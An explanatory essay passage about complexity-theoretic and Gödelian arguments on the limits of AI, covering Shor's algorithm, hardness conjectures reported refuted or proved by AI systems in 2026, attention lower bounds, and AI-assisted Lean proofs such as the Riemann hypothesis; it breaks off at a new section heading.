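A large quantum computer would break RSA with a method Peter Shor published in 1994. To factor a number N, the method uses a repeating pattern in the remainders when powers of another number are divided by N. For example, the powers of 2 leave remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on when divided by 15, repeating every four steps. So 15 divides 2⁴ − 1, which equals (2² − 1)(2² + 1), and this gives the factors 3 and 5. For a large N, the pattern can take almost N/2 steps to repeat, and no one has published a fast classical method for finding its length. Shor's method finds it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of digits in N.

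Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break a 2048-bit key. The largest number credited to Shor's method on real hardware is 21, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). But the estimated requirements have fallen, much as the classical estimates did. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimate for breaking such a key fell from a billion physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. By 2025 it was below one million.

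Several of the systems meant to replace RSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved these problems hard either. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some of them whose running time grows much more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of 21 cryptographers, found that at the key sizes now in use the new attack takes vastly more computation than the old ones, which are themselves far from feasible. The group advised organisations to keep moving away from systems such as RSA, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources.

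## Satisfiability and the hardness conjectures settled in 2026

Computer scientists believe that factoring and many other problems are hard, but they cannot prove it. They have derived hundreds of conditional lower bounds from a few conjectures about how long particular problems take to solve, and some arguments about the limits of AI rely on those bounds. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several of the conjectures within weeks. They disproved four of the best known and proved two. The most famous, P ≠ NP, is still open.

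### 3-SAT as the model problem

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300.

A programmer can rewrite this problem as a logical formula about 300 seats, with one variable for each statement of the form "user u sits in seat s". The clauses require that every seat has a user, that no user has two seats, and that two users who are not friends never both have seats. Any way of making the formula true gives a group of 300 mutual friends. 3-SAT allows only three terms in each clause, but extra variables can split the longer ones. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or h" and "c or d or not h", where h is a new variable. Some choice of h satisfies both exactly when at least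 one of the original four terms is true.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem whose solutions are easy to check can be translated in this way, and Leonid Levin independently found the same result. The formula describes a computer checking a proposed solution, and its clauses force each step of the check to follow from the one before. Since then, researchers have usually shown that a new problem is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into it, directly or through a chain of other problems.

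### Why solvers cope with millions of variables

Engineers use such translations to solve practical problems. To check whether a circuit can ever give a wrong output, for instance, a chip designer translates the question into a formula and runs a program called a SAT solver on it. If no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, the circuit is correct. Solvers routinely settle industrial formulas with millions of variables, although trying every assignment would be infeasible for even 100.

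Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which dates from the 1990s. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. For example, if a clause is "p or q or r" and both p and q are false, then r must be true. The solver continues to guess and deduce until it either satisfies the formula or reaches a contradiction. It then traces the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it. Suppose it has made 50 guesses and only two of them caused the contradiction. The solver adds a new clause that forbids that pair of values, which rules out a quarter of all possible assignments.

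Industrial formulas suit this method. In a formula that describes a circuit, the inputs determine the values of all the other variables, and most contradictions involve only a few nearby components. Researchers still cannot fully explain why the method works so well.

Much smaller formulas can be too hard for a CDCL solver. One describes putting 21 pigeons into 20 holes with no sharing. It has only 420 variables, and it clearly has no solution because there are more pigeons than holes. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the kind of step-by-step reasoning CDCL solvers use needs exponentially many steps on such formulas as the number of pigeons grows. Hard formulas therefore exist, as the worst-case theory holds, but if someone argued that machines can't check chips because 3-SAT is NP-complete, the requirement premise, that checking chips requires solving the hardest formulas, would be false.

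### The two exponential time hypotheses

NP-completeness doesn't establish how slow the best method must be. Trying all assignments of n variables takes 2^n steps. But only one of the eight ways to set a clause's three variables makes the clause false, so a program needs to try only the other seven. Setting variables three at a time this way takes at most about 7^(n/3), or 1.913^n, steps. By 2019 researchers had reduced the base to about 1.307. For 100 variables, that means about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every assignment.

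The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, sets a limit on such progress. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on its hardest inputs, so the base could fall further, but not all the way to 1.

The strong version, SETH, is the conjecture that no algorithm is much faster than exhaustive search, which takes about 2^n steps, once the clauses are long enough. Formally, for any ε > 0, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, where each clause has k terms, in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. One well-known algorithm, for example, takes about (2 − 2/k)^n steps, which is 1.33^n for k = 3, 1.8^n for k = 10 and 1.98^n for k = 100.

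In January 2026 the survey *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* described SETH as "by now a well-accepted hypothesis". But Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist, said in the talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that he believed SETH was false, which he called a minority opinion. He joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime, since a proof of SETH would also settle P versus NP.

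### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH, and therefore SETH, which implies it. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and takes

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a factor that grows only polynomially. The O stands for a constant multiplier. Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, after generating 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, though OpenAI's Lean version has a slightly weaker running time.

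Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments instead of looking for one. The count is a sum over all 2^n assignments, and each assignment contributes a product with one factor per clause: 1 if it satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. How long such a sum takes depends heavily on the order of the calculation. For example, the expression

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) × (c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ)

takes 2n + 1 multiplications as it stands, or 2,001 for n = 1,000. Multiplied out, it has a million terms.

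In a hard formula, the variables are so entangled that no single order lets the program compute the whole sum quickly. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, explains how to avoid this problem in a simpler setting. The program splits the count into smaller pieces that are added or subtracted, chooses a fast order for each piece, and then repeats the process on the pieces. According to Fischer, Anthropic's algorithm has the same three ingredients and OpenAI's follows a similar idea.

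The rewriting in Fischer's paper relies on an identity that anyone can check with school algebra. In its smallest form it is

u₁₂v₁₂ + u₂₁v₂₁ = (u₁₂v₂₁ + u₂₁v₁₂) + (u₁₂ − u₂₁)(v₁₂ − v₂₁).

If u₁₂ = 2, u₂₁ = 3, v₁₂ = 5 and v₂₁ = 7, this gives 31 = 29 + 2. The right-hand side can take less work to compute because each u and v is a product of entries from large tables, and swapping the partners changes which tables share an index. In Fischer's case, one index then appears in only two of the four tables, so the program can sum over it by fast matrix multiplication. If the two indices each take q values, the identity replaces q² terms with q swapped terms and q(q − 1)/2 corrections. For q = 10, that is 55 terms instead of 100. However, the tables inside each term grow, which cancels nearly all of the saving.

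Fischer's problem is to find four points in a network of triples such that every three of them form a triple in the network. The obvious method takes n⁴ steps, and the new one takes n^3.99999. ChatGPT and Claude did most of the work. Three mathematicians had earlier proved that n⁴ could not be beaten by any method in a broad class that uses one fixed order. Their theorem still holds, but it does not cover methods that use different orders for different terms.

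Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof that ETH is false. A month later, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reported another, an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They explored the problem with ChatGPT but credit the main ideas to themselves.

### No effect on practice

The new running time improves on exhaustive search only for enormous formulas. The table shows the exponent in OpenAI's bound as a fraction of n, assuming base-2 logarithms and a constant multiplier of 1.

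| Number of variables n | log log n / √log n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 |

The older algorithm runs in 1.307^n time, or about 2^(0.386n). By a rough estimate, the new algorithm becomes faster at about 2^560 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's settings to calculate how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. For the version that achieves the stated running time, the formula needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. On any formula a computer could store, the algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search, and much slower than an ordinary solver. Fortnow predicts that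 no version of it will ever beat CDCL.

It also gives nothing new for many other NP-complete problems, as Fortnow explained on the Computational Complexity blog, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. A natural translation of the travelling salesman problem, for example, has one variable for each city in each position on the tour, so 100 cities need 10,000 variables. Taking somewhat fewer than 2^10,000 steps is no help when the best direct method takes roughly 2^100.

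Theorists who relied on ETH can keep most of their results in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It shows that the conjecture is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms are much slower than that. For example, ETH implies that finding a route that visits every point exactly once, in a network of n points drawn without crossing lines, takes about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. The older conjecture still implies that it takes more than 2^(n^0.49) steps.

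### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other conjectures had been refuted earlier in October. They stated that the textbook methods for two problems that computers solve easily were nearly the fastest possible. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had improved these times only marginally, and researchers inferred that many problems in geometry, text processing and network analysis could not be solved much faster either.

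*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that solve 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and APSP in n^2.9995. Claude discovered the central method, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. The method multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but calculates only some entries of the result, skipping the operations that the others would need. Researchers had already shown how to turn a fast method for this task into fast methods for 3SUM and APSP, and had meant this as evidence that the task was hard. The task turned out to be easier than expected, so the same conversions now give faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many related problems, including one used to compare the structures of RNA molecules.

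For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% less than n², and the extra overhead would more than cancel that saving. But the conjectures ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponent, so they were false. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) soon solved 3SUM in less than quadratic time by a different route in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, so the result does not depend on a single technique.

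This episode shows how weak the evidence from failed searches can be. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked comes from a matrix multiplication algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Earlier proofs had also shown that programs restricted to certain simple operations need about n² steps for 3SUM and about n³ for APSP. Those proofs are still correct, but the new algorithms use operations they do not cover.

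### Three results in favour of hardness

AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other, such as "x and y differ by 3" on a clock face. If some solution obeys every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one value and using the rules to work out the others. The conjecture states that the problem becomes hard when a few rules can't be met. If the unknowns can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can.

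The conjecture matters because it limits how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer in the worst case. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and it now follows that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP.

In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only arithmetic. The problem concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the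 permanent has no comparable shortcut.

Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial but is modest at ordinary sizes. If c were 1, it would be about three million for n = 1,000. Fortnow called the result the most important in complexity so far this year, but it does not imply that P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs can also manipulate individual bits, which pure arithmetic cannot do.

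The third result settled how fast matrices can be multiplied using only arithmetic operations. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in training and running neural networks. The school method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.807 in 1969. By August 2026 the exponent had reached 2.371177, and many researchers suspected that it could fall to 2. In October OpenAI reduced it to 2.25. The following month OpenAI proved that any method built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Like the lower bound for sorting by comparisons, this bound covers only one kind of method, and a method that manipulates the bits of the numbers might still be faster.

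### P versus NP and Gasarch's score

After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Fortnow described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes P ≠ NP and that neither a person nor a machine will prove it in his lifetime. He compared setting language models to work on it to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". A proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including every neural network of a practical size, and he sees no good approach.

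He also pointed out that an answer might change little in practice. If P = NP, the fast algorithm might still be too slow to use. If P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks can still solve the cases people care about.

Bill Gasarch had believed in ETH, the 3SUM and APSP conjectures, and the Unique Games Conjecture. On the blog Computational Complexity, he scored himself "1-for-4". Experts rarely publish a bad score, but this one doesn't mean that three in four hardness conjectures are false. With present methods, the first three could only be refuted or stay open, because one new algorithm is enough to refute such a conjecture, whereas a proof would have to exclude all algorithms. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) points out that such a proof is far away, since nobody has proved even that general circuits for any problem in NP must grow faster than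 the input. The Unique Games Conjecture was different because it states that a problem is NP-hard, which a researcher can prove by finding a suitable translation.

The size of the errors matters too. Gasarch was wrong that 3SUM needs n² steps, but it may well need n^1.9. He suggested adopting weaker conjectures, such as that 3SUM needs n^1.5 steps and APSP needs n^2.5, though AI may refute those as well.

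### Which arguments about AI lose support

Arguments about AI that need only P ≠ NP or its version for randomized programs, such as van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, are as well supported as before. Arguments based on ETH can usually be based on the 1990 conjecture instead, with very little loss. Arguments based on SETH are weakened more, because they depend on the exact exponent.

The main example concerns attention, the step in which a language model compares every pair of words in a text. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the work. In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth on every input and remain highly accurate.

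The link between logical formulas and attention is a puzzle called orthogonal vectors. Imagine two lists of N people, each with a calendar of busy and free hours. The task is to find one person from each list who are never busy at the same time. The obvious method compares all N² pairs. A fast method would also solve satisfiability, as follows:

1. Split the n variables of a formula into two halves, and list all 2^(n/2) ways of setting each half.
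2. Give each of these settings a calendar with one hour per clause, marked busy if the setting does not satisfy that clause by itself.
3. Look for two settings, one from each list, that are never busy at the same time. Together they satisfy every clause.

Here N is 2^(n/2), so a method that took N^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95n) steps. SETH ruled that out for long clauses. The last step shows that fast attention would solve the calendar puzzle. Huang and Chen (2026) give a short argument of this kind in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*. If the scores are scaled up enough, attention puts nearly all its weight on the best match, so a program can recover that match's score by rounding the output.

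Refuting SETH broke only the first link in this chain. Solving formulas in 2^(0.95n) steps no longer contradicts anything, but the calendar puzzle may still need about N² steps, and if it does, so does attention. Huang and Chen note that the lower bounds hold if one assumes the puzzle is hard. Nobody has published a refutation of that assumption, but SETH was its main support. Without SETH, the evidence is again that people have looked for a faster method and not found one. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) tries to replace the lost support with a new conjecture about formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows, which OpenAI's algorithm does not cover.

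Even with SETH intact, the bound on attention was a weak basis for claims about what language models cannot do. It concerns worst-case inputs, and Duman Keles and colleagues left open whether typical inputs are as hard. They also showed that attention takes only linear time if it scores matches with a polynomial instead of an exponential function, so a developer can avoid the bound by changing the model. Quadratic growth is manageable in any case, even for a text of a million words.

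Huang and Chen found a faster algorithm for ordinary attention when each word is represented by a short list of numbers. With two or three numbers per word, the running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. With 128, which is common in language models, it grows as the length raised to the power 2 − 2/65, or about 1.97, and constant factors could easily cancel the gain.

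## Undecidability, proof search and machine mathematics

Given enough time, a program can decide whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable by trying every assignment. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program, however long it runs, can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. Some philosophers concluded that human mathematicians can do something no machine can. Others concluded, more practically, that finding proofs will stay as hard for machines as it is for people, and the AI proofs of 2026 tested that claim.

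### What Gödel, Church and Turing proved

Turing's argument starts by supposing that a program D could always tell whether a given program will ever stop. D could then be used to build a program C that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input, and does the opposite. Given its own text, C would stop if it ran for ever and run for ever if it stopped, which is impossible, so D cannot exist. "This program stops" is a mathematical statement, so a program that could decide every mathematical statement could also tell whether any program stops, and therefore cannot exist either.

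Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a program can check its proofs, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it. A version of this follows from Turing's argument. If true axioms settled every statement, a program could decide any of them by checking every string of symbols, in order of length, until it found a proof of the statement or its negation.

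This procedure finds every proof that exists, but very slowly. With 50 symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and few interesting proofs are that short.

### Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. In outline it runs as follows:

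1. Suppose some program produces exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician can establish.
2. If the program is consistent, Gödel's method yields a statement G, roughly "this program never produces G", which is true but which the program cannot produce.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the program cannot produce, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning works for any program.

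The standard reply is that the mathematician cannot see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove that much too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the program is consistent, but a program that reproduced everything a person could establish would be far too complicated for that person to check. It might well be inconsistent, because people are inconsistent too. For example, Gottlob Frege worked for years on axioms for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. If the mathematician does reason consistently, by rules that a program could follow, Gödel's theorem applies to the mathematician as well.

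Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should apply only to what they would accept after careful reflection. But they would still have to know that these idealised beliefs are consistent. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a simpler comparison, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this does not show that they have an ability Lucas lacks.

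Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion, arguing in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

The argument of Lucas and Penrose contains almost no predictions about what machines will be unable to do. It does not identify any open problem that a machine could not solve. Even the Gödel sentence G is unprovable only for one particular program, and another program with one more axiom can prove it.

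### The first theorem provers

In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast a computer chess champion and predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They had some reason for optimism, because their program Logic Theorist, written with Cliff Shaw, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. Logic Theorist used heuristics and could miss a proof. Later programs used methods that were certain to find a proof eventually if there was one. From 1965 many relied on a single rule, resolution, which infers "q or r" from "p or q" and "not p, or r".

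Such a program reaches every consequence of its axioms, including the useless ones. Suppose it starts with 100 statements and one pair in ten yields a new statement. It has about 600 statements after one round, 18,000 after two, 17 million after three, and more than ten trillion after four. In 1973, Lighthill blamed this combinatorial explosion for the disappointing results of theorem proving.

A year later the computer scientist Michael Rabin made a more exact argument. It concerned arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for which a program can decide every statement. With Michael Fischer, Rabin had proved that any such program needs more than

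2^(2^(cn))

steps on some statements of length n, for some constant c and all large enough n. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308. Rabin suggested that, for a general-purpose theorem prover, even rather short statements would often, "perhaps even almost always", need an impractically long proof or computation. The theorem supports only the claim about the hardest statements, so "almost always" was a conjecture. Dean and Naibo note that Rabin also drew attention to the question of which statements mathematicians actually meet.

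No general-purpose prover settled a well-known open problem until 1996, after Simon and Newell's deadline had passed. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The mathematician Steve Winker showed that they are enough if there are two expressions x and y for which "x or y" equals x. William McCune's program EQP then found two such expressions. According to Dean and Naibo, the successful run took eight days and tried to rewrite expressions 2.6 million times, after weeks of failed runs with other settings. The final derivation has 13 lines.

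### Dean and Naibo's argument

Set out in full, Dean and Naibo's 2024 update of Lighthill and Rabin runs as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The difficulty of finding proofs is accurately measured by the complexity of a general problem, that of deciding whether any given statement follows from the axioms.
3. For a wide range of axioms, that problem has very high complexity.
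4. No computer that people can build and use will decide arbitrary instances of a problem that complex.
5. Therefore AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of a central goal of mathematics.

The general problem of deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms is provably very complex for most axioms in use. It is undecidable for any consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Rabin and Fischer proved that for addition alone it takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. Even for the logic of "and", "or" and "not", it is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. Dean and Naibo add that neural networks are subject to the same limits, since they run on classical computer chips.

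They recognised that the weak point was the link between the general problem and the questions mathematicians choose to study, which might be easier than average. Their example is numbers of the form 2^m − 1, for which there is a quick test of primality. The test starts with 4 and repeats one step m − 2 times, which is to square the current value, subtract 2 and keep the remainder after division by 2^m − 1. If the final value is 0, 2^m − 1 is prime, and otherwise it is not. For 2^5 − 1 = 31, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime.

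Dean and Naibo answered this worry by examining what computers had achieved. Besides the Robbins problem, they discussed a SAT solver's 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, but the solver proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof filled 200 terabytes. They also discussed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that looked for large sets of points in an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide, with no three points in a line. A language model wrote short programs to build such sets, and after about 2.5 million rounds the best set had 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

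Dean and Naibo called all three successes brute force, because each program generated candidates and tested them until one worked. They also argued that the statements were of a logically simple kind, which a single example can prove. Examples alone cannot prove the many famous conjectures that say something holds for every number.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is one of these. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and it states that all the zeros except a well-understood series lie on one line. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to an inequality about every positive whole number n:

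sum of the divisors of n ≤ H + e^H ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A program can check one n after another. It would refute the hypothesis if it found a single failure, but it could not prove the hypothesis this way, however many values it checked.

Dean and Naibo expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They did not rule out that a machine might one day settle a famous problem, but wrote that this might be a long way off.

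### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with the whole result formulated in the proof checker Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In October OpenAI settled half of another by proving that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted that proof in November, although they criticised OpenAI for giving too little credit to the human work behind it. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

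The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium problem too. In August Anthropic reported that a Claude model had failed to prove it but had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, published that month, described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

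*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. The account's timeline begins with a related OpenAI result on 6 October and ends 41 days later with a more general form of the hypothesis.

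The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's main library. Several separately written checkers also accepted every step. Two of these checkers have been proved never to accept a false argument, but those proofs assume set theory. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians who trust a proof on paper rely on similar assumptions.

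By contrast, a project announced a week earlier checked cases, verifying the hypothesis in Lean for all zeros up to a height of 10^8 along the line. As theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on a social network for mathematicians, this took 240,000 processor-hours and 240 million lines of code, or 66 million without comments and blank lines. Alpöge's proof covers infinitely many zeros and is about a quarter as long as the 66-million-line count.

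Few people had expected it so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. These were guesses about timing, not arguments that machines could never do it.

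Other AI projects translated existing human proofs into Lean. In September Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles and the Lean version at 43.1 million lines.

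Fifteen people had earlier spent six years on a Lean-style formalisation of just one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). A mainly Chinese team with an AI system then formalised that theorem and three later ones in seven months. In September 2026, one of its members said that a complete formalisation of the classification was still very far off, but less than eight weeks later Axiom finished one.

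| Project | Time | People | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, without AI | 6 years | 15 | Wrote the formal proof |
| Feit–Thompson and three later theorems | 7 months | 6 | Built the system and judged doubtful cases |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 1 | Supervised dozens of agents |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | 31 | Supplied a plan and directed dozens of agents |
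| Riemann hypothesis (new proof) | 41 days for the main steps | 1 | Chose the approach and guided Claude |

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors, only four of them as core contributors.

Formalisation is weaker evidence against Dean and Naibo than a new proof, because they distinguished finding a proof from filling in the details of one that exists. But the two tasks overlap, since Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification, where the team needed a different route. Cook's summary in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) is that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Experts had relied on that proof for decades, which illustrates why the reply to Lucas and Penrose allows for human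 error.

### The premise that failed

The theorems about the general problem are still true, and no computer can decide arbitrary statements. But the requirement premise failed, because the complexity of the general problem does not measure how hard it is to find the proofs mathematicians want. Dean and Naibo's argument relied on "arbitrary statements" to show that the problem is intractable and on "open questions in mathematics" to draw a conclusion about mathematical practice, but the two turned out to be very different.

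Mathematicians choose questions that connect with theories they already have, so a proof can often draw on earlier results. A statement generated at random has no such background. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) includes a reaction from the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who describes Alpöge's argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

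A program can also search for a long proof without considering every sequence of steps. Suppose a proof has 100 steps with ten options at each, giving 10^100 possible sequences. If someone proposes 19 suitable intermediate results, the proof breaks into 20 stretches of five steps. Each stretch has 10^5 sequences, so there are two million to try. If a neural network has learned to narrow the ten options at each step to two likely ones, the total falls to 20 × 2^5, or 640.

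Most of the difficulty then lies in proposing the right intermediate results, and a network may fail to find them. But a proof checker catches bad steps immediately, so a system can tolerate many wrong guesses and learn from them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trained by attempting to prove millions of statements in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way.

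"Brute force" does not describe the Riemann proof either. If each of its 17 million lines had offered only two options, the number of possible versions would have more than five million digits. The hypothesis is a claim about every number, yet a machine proved it, so logical form was a poor guide to which problems machines could solve.

Alpöge is an expert who chose the approach, so the machine did not find the proof alone. That matters for any claim that AI can replace mathematicians. But Dean and Naibo concluded that AI would not make finding proofs substantially easier, and one mathematician working with Claude solved a problem that had been open since 1859. According to the *Quanta* coverage that Torres summarises, most of a set of 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

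Another possible objection is selection bias, since people hear about the problems AI solves, which may just be the ones that suit it, and rarely about its failed attempts. This would be a good reason to discount scattered successes on little-known problems. It has less force here because people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of advanced AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Still, P versus NP and the mass gap remain open, and a few major proofs do not show that AI can solve every famous problem.

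Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and they have not yet learned this from the Riemann proof. Torres notes that Alpöge released only Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao ranked the proof as the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced that day. Lean checks only the formal proof, so a written version may not match it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann argument greatly, and there is no theorem suggesting that machines cannot help with that.

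Undecidability still limits what machines can prove. The continuum hypothesis, for example, states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that, under the same condition, they cannot prove it. No AI system or person will settle it from those axioms. Someone could add an axiom that decides the question, but would then have to persuade other mathematicians to accept it.

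## Claims that language models cannot compute enough

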